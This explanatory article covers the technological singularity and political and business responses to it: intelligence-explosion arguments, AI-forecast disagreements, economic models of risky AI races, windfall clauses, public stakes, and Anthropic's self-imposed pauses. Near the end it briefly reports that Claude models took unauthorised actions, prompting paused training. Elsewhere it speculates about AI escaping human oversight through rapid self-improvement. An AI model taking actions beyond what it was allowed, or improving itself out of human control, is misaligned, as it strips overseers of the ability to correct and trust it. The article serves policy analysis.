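# Political and business responses to a possible technological singularity

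## What a technological singularity is and who could influence it

A technological singularity is a supposed point after which machine-driven change is too fast for people to predict or steer. In the usual account of how it might happen, people build an artificial intelligence (AI) system that is good at building AI systems, that system builds a better one, and the process speeds up until its makers can no longer follow it. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers have discussed the idea since the 1950s. It has recently become a practical matter for companies and governments because frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to help build the next ones.

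People disagree about whether a singularity will happen at all, and about whether anybody could do much about it.

### Good's argument and Vinge's word

The core argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, needed only a few lines for it:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it far surpasses any human being, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
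2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still, and so on. Good named this an "intelligence explosion" and expected it to leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He opens his abstract by claiming that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good (1962) had already outlined a plan that starts with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times more on one at the level of a human baby, and a little more again on a baby Newton. People would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

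Anyone who grants that a machine meets the definition in step 1, by beating every human at every intellectual task, has more or less granted step 3 as well. Step 4 is harder to establish, because an explosion requires a series of better machines that arrive quickly and keep coming, and none of the four steps specifies a rate.

Good's steps are compatible with either an explosion in machine ability or a plateau, as an invented example shows. Suppose the first machine needs 12 months to design its successor, the successor needs 6 months to design the next, that one needs 3, and so on. The times add up to 24 months, so an unlimited number of generations fits into two years. If instead every design takes 12 months but the gains shrink, from 12 points on some scale of ability to 6, then 3, and so on, the total gain never exceeds 24 points. Only evidence about how AI research responds to more and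 better researchers can settle which outcome to expect.

The present use of the word "singularity" comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) uses the word for a point where "our models must be discarded". Vinge knew that John von Neumann had used it earlier, in a conversation about accelerating technological progress, but he thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential to the singularity. Without it, he wrote, the world would get only a glut of technical riches. He thought Good had described the runaway growth in intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge believed that if the singularity is possible, competition makes it unavoidable, though people are free to set the initial conditions.

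There is little reason to be confident in either man's dates. Good predicted that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built within the twentieth century, but none was. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

Technology could speed up the whole economy without any machine designing its successor, so Vinge's contrast between a runaway and a glut of riches is worth keeping. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, summarises an essay on this by Tim Genewein of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Genewein writes of "cognitive industrialisation", the mass cheapening of intellectual work. If present trends hold, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today might need $1,000 worth in ten years, a millionfold drop, or roughly fourfold a year. This is slightly below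 the 4.5-fold annual drop implied by his growth rates for computing power per dollar (1.5 times a year) and the efficiency of training algorithms (3 times a year at the low end).

Human engineers could deliver all of that. The upheaval would be enormous, but its pace would depend on chip factories, power stations and budgets, which governments know how to count, tax and license. In an intelligence explosion, the change would come from AI systems running on a few companies' computers, and its pace could shift before anyone outside those companies noticed.

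The two can overlap. Genewein thinks the speed and number of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) might be enough to produce some forms of superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across most domains. He lists self-improvement as one of four routes to it, along with larger models, new kinds of models, and large numbers of agents working together.

### Why speed matters to politics

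Suppose a legislature takes two years to pass a law and bring it into force, and AI capability doubles every four months. Capability would double six times in those two years, so the law would first apply to systems 64 times as capable as those that existed when drafting began.

These numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not a forecast. They also don't specify what is being multiplied by 64, and nobody has a unit of capability on which 64 times the score means 64 times the danger. If capability is measured by the length of job that a system can finish alone, it rises from one hour to eight working days. That would make a qualitative difference to an office, but a legislator could learn little from it about weapons or fraud.

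The comparison between institutions is more robust than the number itself. On the same assumption, a company that can halt a project within a week acts on a system about 4 percent more capable than the one that first caused concern, while an official who needs six months acts on one nearly three times as capable. If progress accelerates so that each doubling takes a tenth less time than the last, eight doublings fit into the legislature's two years, and the system becomes 256 times as capable.

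A slow legislature can still act early by writing rules for systems that do not exist yet. Such a rule can set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which extra safeguards or limits apply. The legislature can also give an official the power to act within days. Governments and companies can also try to lengthen the doubling time, either through "pacing", which means deliberately slowing development without stopping it, or through a "pause", which is a temporary stop to a defined kind of training, testing or release.

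### Partial and full self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to build better AI. It is partial when people direct the work, and full when a model builds its successor with no human involvement. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes a loop in which a company hands a large share of its coding and experiments to its AI, so the next model arrives sooner. That model takes over more of the work, and the one after it arrives sooner still. Each round also leaves less time to check that a model is safe before it starts helping to build the next.

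The partial kind already exists. METR, an independent group that assesses AI risk, estimates that the frontier company Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it was a year earlier, mostly because AI is helping with the research.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that self-improvement has no single moment of onset, so no sharp line separates partial self-improvement from the full kind. He still finds it useful to speak of a point at which people are dropping out of the loop and each advance is speeding up the next. On the account he reports, people remain in the loop for now because of their "research taste", a sense for which ideas deserve an experiment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, marks the far end with the "superhuman AI researcher", which exists once a company would rather rely on its automated researchers alone than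 on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

Forecasts of when this will happen differ by more than twenty years. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. thezvi puts the chance of the superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 at somewhat under half. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, expects much faster gains within a year or two. LEAP, a panel of experts who answered in April and May, expects slower progress. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that the panel's median year for artificial general intelligence is 2050, strictly defined as AI that outdoes top-tenth experts at 90 percent of non-physical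 work, at no more than five times the human cost. Lee also notes that the investor Nathan Benaich's *State of AI Report* predicts "AGI 2027" without defining it. Part of the spread therefore comes from people forecasting different events, and part from the panel having answered before METR published, but the rest is real disagreement. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses OpenAI's and Google's own records of internal work and finds that AI succeeds 80 percent of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI (after his adjustments) and nine at Google. This weakens forecasts that extrapolate from tidy benchmark tasks more than it weakens the forecast by Lifland and colleagues, who rely most on METR's estimate of Anthropic's actual pace. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored eighteen months of predictions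 and found that superforecasters, people with strong records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The poor recent record of slower forecasts is a reason to discount 2050, but it does not establish 2027, a forecast that also assumes nobody deliberately slows AI progress.

### Where someone can step in

Different people can intervene at each stage of an AI model's development and use. In training, a company runs enormous amounts of data through many thousands of chips to produce the model. The company then uses the model for its own work, including AI research, which is called internal deployment. It may release the model to customers weeks or months later, or not at all.

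Most product regulation focuses on the last stage, as when a regulator approves a medicine before pharmacies may sell it. The self-improvement loop, however, runs in training and internal deployment and needs no customers. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi relays Peter Wildeford's observation that companies hold unreleased models more powerful than any the public can use, and that the acceleration is visible only when those models are counted. A company could withhold a model from the public on safety grounds and still use it to develop its successor. A rule that applies only at release would not prevent this, although a company that cannot sell a model has less money to train the next one.

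The levers are spread over many hands.

| Who | What they can do | Where it takes effect first |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Decide what to train, whether a model may do AI research, and when to release it | Any stage |
| Investors | Supply or withhold money; choose or press directors | Training |
| Employees | Refuse work, resign, tell outsiders what is going on | Training and internal deployment |
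| Legislatures | Set duties, thresholds, penalties and bans | Any stage the law names, after a delay |
| Executives (presidents, ministers, agencies) | Control exports, issue orders, set terms for government purchases | Chip supply and release |
| Courts | Award damages, order a company to stop, uphold or strike down laws | Usually after release or harm |
| Chip suppliers | Sell, ration or refuse hardware | Training |
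| Foreign states | Back their own developers, host data centres, join or reject agreements | Training |

Companies can act fastest because they don't need anyone else's consent. Chief executives are not the only people with influence inside them. Christiano, who thinks the industry should probably slow down now, sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and on the committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI. Companies also control much of what outsiders know. As Way Into AI's *What mattered · week 47* (2026) points out, most of the evidence on self-improvement still comes from the laboratories, so a legislature that wants to set a threshold has to rely heavily on figures from the firms it wants to regulate.

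Some kinds of influence work only through another actor. The American government makes no advanced AI chips, but it can restrict where Nvidia, the leading designer of them, may sell. According to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia stopped shipping AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026, after Washington tightened its restrictions to keep Chinese users from reaching such chips through data centres abroad. The company had already stopped selling them to China. The same digest carries a Bloomberg report that Nvidia chips without approval for export to China had turned up in at least two data centres there, so the restrictions are not fully effective. States within a federation can also exert influence. Way Into AI reports that California has sued OpenAI and proposed a shutdown power, which would let officials act while a danger is still in progress,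 whereas a lawsuit usually responds to something a company has already done.

Foreign states could also influence a singularity without training advanced AI themselves. Lifland and colleagues warn that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe and perhaps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. A government that wants its own companies to slow down therefore has to consider what foreign rivals might steal as well as what they might build.

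## Why competing firms may take too much risk

A company can halt a dangerous project within a week, but only if the people who run and fund it want to. Two simple models describe conditions in which they would not, even though nobody wants a disaster. In James Miller's model, the problem comes from the way investors count their gains, and it arises even when a company has no competitors. In the model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, it comes from rivalry. A measure that fixes one problem can leave the other unchanged.

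### Miller's investors

The economist Miller, in *Some Economic Incentives Facing a Business* (2012), considers a firm trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). He allows three outcomes:

- **Unsuccessful.** The firm fails and its investors lose their money.
- **Riches.** The firm succeeds and its investors become enormously wealthy.
- **Foom.** The AI sets off a change so drastic that money loses its value. Everyone may be dead, or nothing may be scarce any more, or a new order may have ignored the old property rights.

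Shares in the firm pay off only under Riches. Under Foom they are worthless, but so is every other investment, which leaves a shareholder no worse off than someone who bought government bonds. In *James Miller on Unusual Incentives Facing AGI Companies*, an interview with MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, Miller compares this to betting that an asteroid will miss the Earth. It is sensible to bet everything on a miss because nobody will be alive to collect after a hit.

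In an invented example of how this affects a firm's choices, an investor has $100. An ordinary fund would turn it into $110. Shares in the AGI firm would turn it into $800 under Riches and nothing otherwise. The firm can choose among three research plans.

| Plan | Riches | Unsuccessful | Foom | Average payout if money keeps its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 10% | 90% | 0% | $80 |
| Reckless, Foom is extinction | 10% | 10% | 80% | $400 |
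| Reckless, but a safety framework makes Foom a utopia | 9% | 11% | 80% | $360 |

The cautious plan can't attract the investor, because $80 is less than $110. The reckless plan is no more likely to produce Riches, yet it looks far better to the investor, because in most of the cases where the firm would have failed, the ordinary fund is now worthless too. Money keeps its value only 20 percent of the time under this plan, and in half of those cases the shares pay $800.

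The last row shows that investors ignore utopia as well. The safety framework replaces an 80 percent chance of extinction with an 80 percent chance of paradise, yet the investor's valuation falls by $40 because the framework lowers the chance of Riches by one percentage point. Miller suggests that a firm might even deliberately make its software incompatible with a framework for friendly AGI, though he allows that it might adopt a framework that made plain failure less likely.

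Selfish investors may fund a reckless plan even though it could kill them. Miller illustrates this with a mine that may contain a precious metal but may also contain a monster that will destroy civilisation. Each investor can reason that the miners will find the money elsewhere, and that if these miners don't dig, somebody else will. For most investors, contributing $100 barely changes the chance of catastrophe. Since they bear the risk whether or not they invest, they may as well buy a share of the mine.

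The example leaves out the option of spending the money now. Under the reckless plan, $100 of shares brings $80 on average, counting Foom as $0, and a person could have enjoyed the $100 today. In *Miller's Singularity Rising*, a review of Miller's later book, Hanson credits Miller with a similar idea, that development might slow just before an expected explosion if investors think people who stayed out will gain or lose as much as they do.

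The economist Robin Hanson also wrote the printed comment on Miller's chapter. He accepts Miller's logic but rejects the scenario, in which a single public firm builds the whole system at once and remakes the world before anyone can react. Hanson expects an industry in which many firms each make a small part, compete with others making the same part, and improve it gradually. He adds that ambitious, risky projects tend to happen in private firms. By his figures, a controlling shareholder manages 83.2 percent of private U.S. firms, and such an owner would probably give some thought to scenarios in which money loses its value.

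In the MIRI interview, Miller concedes that his analysis is worthless to anyone who thinks an intelligence explosion is sufficiently unlikely, and that evidence from past technologies supports Hanson's side. He still thinks there is a significant chance that an AI could go from human level to vastly smarter within days, by testing improved copies of itself and replacing itself with the better ones.

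If the reckless plan has a 5 percent chance of Foom instead of 80, and the other 85 percent is plain failure, its payout rises from $80 to only about $84, still well below $110. So Miller's distortion is serious only if a singularity is fairly likely to arrive before investors cash in.

The industry that has grown since 2012 differs from both men's pictures. Several companies compete and improve their products step by step, as Hanson expected, but each trains a whole general-purpose model. They did most of this as private firms, but Gulf News' *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that Anthropic now trades on Nasdaq, so a public firm of roughly Miller's kind exists. Hanson also said he would have liked to see market failures under less extreme circumstances. Company law creates one, because shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. If a company worth $100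 billion causes $500 billion of damage, its victims bear most of the loss, even if money keeps its value.

### The race to the precipice

Miller's firm has no rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, study several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and they drop the indifference to catastrophe. Every team in their model counts a disaster as the worst thing that can happen. The model has five quantities:

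- **Capability, c.** How good a team is at building AI. Each team draws its capability at random from the range between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- **Safety, s.** The precautions a team takes, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). If the team wins, s is also the chance that its AI avoids disaster.
- **Score, c − s.** Precautions slow a team down, one for one. The highest score wins, and only the winner's safety matters.
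- **Enmity, e.** How much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins.
- **Advantage, d.** The gap in capability between the leader and the runner-up, which the paper writes as Δ.

If every team knows every other team's capability, how safe the leader will be depends on what the runner-up would gain by taking fewer safety precautions.

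1. The leader chooses some level of safety s. If the runner-up lets it win, the runner-up can expect (1 − e)s, the value of a rival's success times the chance of success.
2. To win instead, the runner-up has to make up the gap d. It must cut its own safety to just below s − d. It then expects roughly s − d, because its own success is worth 1.
3. Undercutting therefore pays when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > d/e.
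4. The leader wants as much safety as it can keep without losing the race. So it settles at s = d/e when d is below e, and at full safety when d is e or more.

This matches the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for public information. They explain in words that, at that level, the runner-up's gain from winning no longer makes up for the extra risk. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) writes out the payoffs and uses the same formula.

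If the leader has an advantage of d = 0.2 and enmity is 1, safety is 0.2/1 = 0.2, so the race ends in disaster four times in five. If enmity is 0.4, safety rises to 0.2/0.4 = 0.5, and if enmity is 0.2, the leader takes every precaution. With enmity at 0.4, a leader that tried to hold safety at 0.8 could be beaten by a runner-up with safety just under 0.6. Winning that way would be worth about 0.6 to the runner-up, while losing would be worth only (1 − 0.4) × 0.8 = 0.48, so the runner-up would cut safety and the leader would have to cut its own in reply. The cuts stop when the leader's safety reaches 0.5, because winning with safety of 0.3 and losing to the leader are then both worth 0.3 to the runner-up.

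A team racing alone in this model would choose full safety, since it has nothing to gain from a disaster. The firm Miller describes would still take risks without competitors, because its investors don't care about disasters that would make money worthless. Merging all the AI companies into one would therefore remove the risk caused by racing, but not the risk caused by investors' indifference to such disasters.

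Armstrong and colleagues also ask what happens when there are more teams and when teams know less. If a team has no information, even about its own capability, cutting its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway, where n is the number of teams. The expected gain equals the expected loss at s = µ/(en), or teams choose full safety if that exceeds 1. The table applies the paper's formulas to a maximum capability of µ = 1.5.

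| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% chance of disaster | 50% | 52% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

More teams make every column worse here. With public information, this is because the best two teams are closer in capability. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), so going from two teams to five halves it, from 0.5 to 0.25. More teams can reduce risk, however, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters much more than corner-cutting. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent, because only weak teams cut corners and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals.

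More surprisingly, the race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing about capabilities as when they know something, because no team can tell how much it would have to cut safety to win. Once capabilities are public, the runner-up can tell exactly, and the leader knows how small its lead is. When enmity is low, public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge, as the last two rows show.

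The harm in the model comes from rivals learning about one another's capabilities, so the result doesn't count against every kind of disclosure by AI companies. A confidential report to a regulator would not cause that harm. The model also doesn't cover disclosure of safety practices, which might let a company prove that it isn't cutting corners.

The percentages are not forecasts, since nobody has measured enmity or capability in these units. The direction of the results also depends on a few strong assumptions. One is that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. Some safety work makes a product more reliable and easier to sell, and to that extent the pressure to skimp disappears. Anthropic hopes for a "race to the top", in which rivals copy one another's safety practices, which relies on a similar effect. Another assumption is that the race ends once, with one winner, while real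 AI companies sell competing products year after year. A third is that teams choose their level of safety only once, so they can't bargain, retaliate or build trust.

Relaxing the last assumption doesn't necessarily help. Bova and colleagues cite work by Han and others in which firms learn by watching one another and, without policy incentives, still often ignore safety norms in the hope of beating their rivals. Another assumption is too optimistic, because the model caps enmity at 1, which leaves out anyone who would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

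### Second prizes, public buyers and safety taxes

The formula s = d/e suggests that governments might reduce risk by making losing less painful (lower e) or by making it less profitable to win by cutting corners. The economist Wim Naudé proposes ways to do both in the World Economic Forum's *How governments can halt the rise of unfriendly, unstoppable super-AI*, an article based on his work with Nicola Dimitri. Their model treats the race as a bidding contest and, as Bova and colleagues point out, does not discuss safety. We can therefore test their proposals in the race model, starting from an advantage of 0.2 and enmity of either 0.4 or 1.

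Naudé's second prize is an offer by governments to buy an AI that falls just short of superintelligence, so that the race is no longer winner-takes-all. If the loser receives a prize worth a fifth of the winner's, provided there is no disaster, losing hurts less and enmity falls by 0.2. When enmity falls from 0.4 to 0.2, safety rises from 0.5 to 1. When it falls from 1 to 0.8, safety rises only from 0.2 to 0.25.

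The prize would have to be huge. If winning is worth $1 trillion, a fifth of that is $200 billion. The prize would also draw more money into the race, which World Economic Forum counts as a benefit because better-funded teams become more capable. Someone who wants AI development to slow down would see this as a drawback, especially if an almost-superintelligence could be used to build a true superintelligence. New entrants attracted by the prize would also narrow the gap between the leading teams.

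Through public procurement, governments could refuse to buy any AI that fails a safety standard. Suppose the standard is 0.9 and government contracts make up a quarter of the winner's prize. To overtake a fully safe leader, a runner-up has to drop its safety just below 0.8. It then fails the standard and loses the government contracts, so its expected payoff is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. With enmity of 0.4, it also gets 0.6 by letting the leader win, so it has no reason to cut safety, and the leader can stay fully safe. With enmity of 1, losing is worth nothing to the runner-up, so it will cut safety unless the government is the only customer.

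A safety-linked tax follows the same pattern. Naudé wants the tax rate on whoever builds a superintelligence to depend on how friendly the AI is. If the tax takes a share of 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level, a winner with safety of 0.8 keeps 80 percent of its prize. When enmity is 0.4, this tax raises the leader's safety from 0.5 to about 0.96. When enmity is 1, it has no effect, because winning is still better than losing even after a heavy tax. Only confiscation would deter such a rival, and Naudé says that a high enough rate amounts to nationalisation.

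The tax also works on Miller's investors, unlike the race model's other remedies. In the earlier example, a 75% tax on the winnings from the reckless plan cuts its payout from $400 to $100, below the $110 from the ordinary fund. But the tax can't be collected after a catastrophe, so it has to fall on firms that took the risk and avoided one. The assessor must show that a company's AI might easily have failed, even though it has just worked well.

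The main objection to both the tax and the procurement standard is that s may be hard to establish. In the model everybody knows s, but in reality a company may not know its own, and it will dispute any figure that costs it money. Companies can also move abroad, and Naudé accepts that taxes of this sort may need better international coordination. He still thinks a single country or bloc could bear the cost of tackling the problem, with everyone else sharing the benefit.

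### The Windfall Clause

A gentler approach is the Windfall Clause, which O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in a 2020 GovAI report. AI firms would commit in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits they eventually make from transformative AI. A "windfall" means profits that no firm could earn without a fundamental, economically transformative breakthrough.

The proposal was about fairness. According to *FHI Report*, a summary posted online, the money could compensate people who lose their jobs to AI, and the pledge would let companies show credibly that they mean to serve the common good. Bova and colleagues noticed that it should also make the race safer.

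Suppose every company promises to give away a share τ of its winnings. A company minds seeing that money go to the agreed causes, but less than it minds a disaster. Call this "donation enmity", w. It runs from 0, where a donation is as good as keeping the money, to 1, where a donation is as bad as a disaster. Victory is now worth 1 − τw, and the difference between winning and losing shrinks from e to e(1 − τ). Dividing the second by the first gives the enmity that counts:

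effective enmity = e(1 − τ) / (1 − τw)

If companies pledge half their winnings and w is 0.2, enmity falls from 0.4 to about 0.22 and the leader's safety rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the runner-up's from 0.3 to 0.63, because the better chance of receiving a prize more than makes up for its smaller size. A pledge of about 56 percent would bring the leader to full safety.

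Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining under a wide range of conditions, and that this range usually widens as the race gets more dangerous. For two companies with µ = 2 and enmity of 0.5, even a pledge of everything is worth signing before anyone knows who is ahead, if w is at most about 0.4. They also find that companies would rarely prefer having no clause once they learn their positions, though the leader will want to weaken it. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it is already fully safe, because it gives up money and gets nothing back.

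Getting every company to sign is difficult because those that stay out also benefit from the safer race. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause should bind only once all competitors have signed. Enforcement is harder, because a company with a superintelligence might be able to disrupt the lawsuit meant to make it pay. Bova and colleagues reply that companies have a lot to gain from a clause, so they have a strong incentive to find a credible way to commit. However, this incentive doesn't guarantee that such a way exists.

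In the discussion under *FHI Report*, a former equity analyst raises objections that the model leaves out. Investors will prefer companies that haven't signed the clause, so the more responsible companies may fall behind. A 25 percent corporate tax and a 50 percent clause would together reduce a 20 percent return to 5 percent, and many good projects would not happen. Exempting newly issued shares would reassure investors, but a start-up could then keep issuing them until the clause covered only about 1 percent of the company. The analyst also questions why the clause should target large profits, since they are not in themselves a harm.

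The proposal's defender in that discussion accepts that the clause would discourage some innovation. He compares the clause to a fuel tax that pays for roads, since fuel use is an imperfect measure of road wear but is correlated with it.

The discussion also includes a plan for shareholders of rival companies to insure one another in this way, but the defender thinks it would conflict with antitrust law.

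The clause does little to change the incentives of Miller's investors. Giving away half of all winnings cuts the reckless plan's payout from $400 to $200 and the cautious plan's from $80 to $40, so the reckless plan still pays more.

O'Keefe and colleagues wanted companies to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of a windfall, when the promise would cost them little. That time may have passed. Gulf News reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in a funding round before its listing. Anthropic has since made a smaller promise, saying in October 2026 that it would commit 5 percent of its shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approved, according to Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*. This would bring the total set aside for the "public good" to roughly 20 percent. The company has not settled who will benefit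 or how the fund will make decisions. If every company pledged 20 percent on the terms of the earlier example, the leader's safety would rise from 0.5 to 0.6. A pledge by one company would raise it less, because its rivals would still keep everything they won.

### Public ownership

Governments could take a share without waiting for a pledge. In August 2025 the American government converted grants into a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel, Tom's Hardware reports. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" to give citizens a share in AI-driven growth, and American Action Forum, a think tank, cites reports that the company could donate shares to start it. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately pitching officials on a government stake for some time. By July the figure under discussion was 5 percent.

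Senator Bernie Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The government would get voting rights and equal representation on each board, which it could use to block harmful decisions. According to Tom's Hardware, his office valued the resulting fund at $7 trillion, enough to pay every American a yearly dividend of $1,000.

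In the race model, a public stake has the same financial effect as a pledge of the same size. If all the companies hand over 5 percent and value the public's gain as highly as in the earlier example, safety rises from 0.50 to 0.52. At 50 percent it rises to 0.9. But companies may dislike what the government does with the money. If w is 0.8 instead of 0.2, a 50 percent stake raises safety only to 0.6, and the leader's payoff falls from 0.5 to 0.36. The leader would never agree to that, which is a reason to require the stake by law. Money is also only part of what makes losing painful, so an indirect share in the winner will do little to console a founder who longs to be first.

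The votes attached to a government's shares could matter more than the dividends. An owner with equal stakes in every company has no financial reason to care which of them wins, so its enmity is close to zero. Some private investors already hold stakes in several competitors. Gulf News reports that MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, though this doesn't necessarily give it control of any of them. A government with half the votes in each American company could restrain them all at once, but this would not affect competition between countries. Unlike Miller's small investors, a government is also large enough for its decision to change the odds of a catastrophe, and its voters have reason to care about outcomes in which money is worthless.

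It is doubtful that a government would use its votes that way. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) argues that public stakes make companies more likely to influence the government. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns large holdings in oil companies and does not seem to have steered them towards environmental policies, while the country's dependence on those companies has held back its own climate action. The article recommends keeping the two aims separate and sharing the wealth through taxes. Prospect likewise expects that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would want those companies to succeed, and adds that the shares may be wildly overpriced.

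Werd I/O, which is critical of OpenAI's offer, doubts that a government's financial interest always outweighs other concerns. Britain earns a lot of tax from fossil fuels and has still promoted electric cars, and governments tax cigarettes while controlling them tightly. Those examples weaken the objection, but they involve only tax revenue, whereas a government that owns half a company also loses capital when it imposes a costly rule. A pause in AI development could wipe out much of a $7 trillion fund whose dividends voters have come to rely on.

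None of these stakes exists yet. The Next Web reports that Sanders's bill is widely considered unlikely to pass. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that President Trump, asked about investing in the two companies, said "I might" and pointed to the Intel deal. That deal gave the government no board seat, so a deal on the same terms would bring in money without the votes.

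## Anthropic's limits on itself

A company can take more care without waiting for a tax, a procurement rule or a pledge from its rivals. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in 2021 out of concern about safety, and the company has published limits on its own work since 2023. It loosened those limits in February 2026 and announced new ones that November, eleven days after its shares began trading.

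### The promise to pause

Under its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic named abilities that would make a model dangerous, tested its models for them, and decided which safeguards each level of ability required. According to PC Gamer, the company promised that if a model approached a threshold before the safeguards were ready, it would stop training more powerful models or hold back release until the safeguards were in place.

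The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, modeled on the safety rules of biological laboratories. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), relaying Bloomberg's reporting, describes the two levels that mattered at the time. A level 2 model might give instructions for a biological weapon, but unreliably and in no more detail than a web search. A level 3 model could substantially help someone with basic technical knowledge to make or use such a weapon. At level 3, Anthropic had to protect the model better against theft and block dangerous answers. If it couldn't do so at once, it had to weaken the model deliberately or postpone its release.

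By 2025 the thresholds also covered self-improvement. According to NBC Miami, Anthropic would add protections before rolling out a model that could do the whole job of one of its entry-level researchers, or that sped up the growth of AI capability too much.

In February 2025, shortly before the launch of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, safety staff warned Amodei that the model might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were preparing their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He delayed the launch for almost a week of tests, which showed that the model was less capable than the staff had feared. The policy could therefore delay a product under commercial pressure, at least for a few days. Because the tests eased the staff's concern, the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have waited a year for a safeguard.

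In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause, which Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* describes as a pledge to halt progress on new models if they advanced faster than the company's safety mechanisms. According to PC Gamer, Anthropic reasoned that one company achieves little by stopping while everyone else continues. Anthropic would still consider a delay, but only while it held a significant lead.

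This is close to how the leader behaves in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, where a team is only as safe as its lead allows. But in that model, holding firm can still make the outcome safer. In the earlier example, the leader that held its safety at 0.8 lost to a runner-up with just under 0.6, which is still safer than the 0.5 at which the leader could have won. Anthropic's argument is stronger if keeping the promise means leaving the race, because the remaining companies might then be so evenly matched that they cut safety further.

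Anthropic broke no law by rewriting the policy, which it describes as voluntary. It keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet California's SB 53 and other legal requirements.

Anthropic continued to hold models back. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on an independent blog hostile to the company, relays Amodei's statement that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The company then paused some training after Claude models took unauthorised actions. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that it moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and that each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job.

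Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune that such slowdowns were a good first step, but he objected that companies were deciding on them case by case. He said the public needs a pace it can predict and verify. The 2023 policy was more predictable than these case-by-case decisions.

### The steps of November 2026

On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed principles for a law on frontier companies and described the steps Anthropic was already taking without one. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* gives the fullest account of these steps. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* adds details about releases and the research that continues.

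| Step | What it restrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier | Using that model for research meant to make future models more capable | Security, alignment and safety work, once Anthropic has cleared the model for internal use; all research by people and older models |
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks, from November to January | The first stage of training for the next model, when it learns from a huge body of data | Smaller research projects; work on existing models |
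| Hold on some releases | General release of certain advanced models that fall short of Anthropic's standards | Models already on sale |
| Limit on internal use | The company's own use of one model while tests continue | Internal use of its other models |
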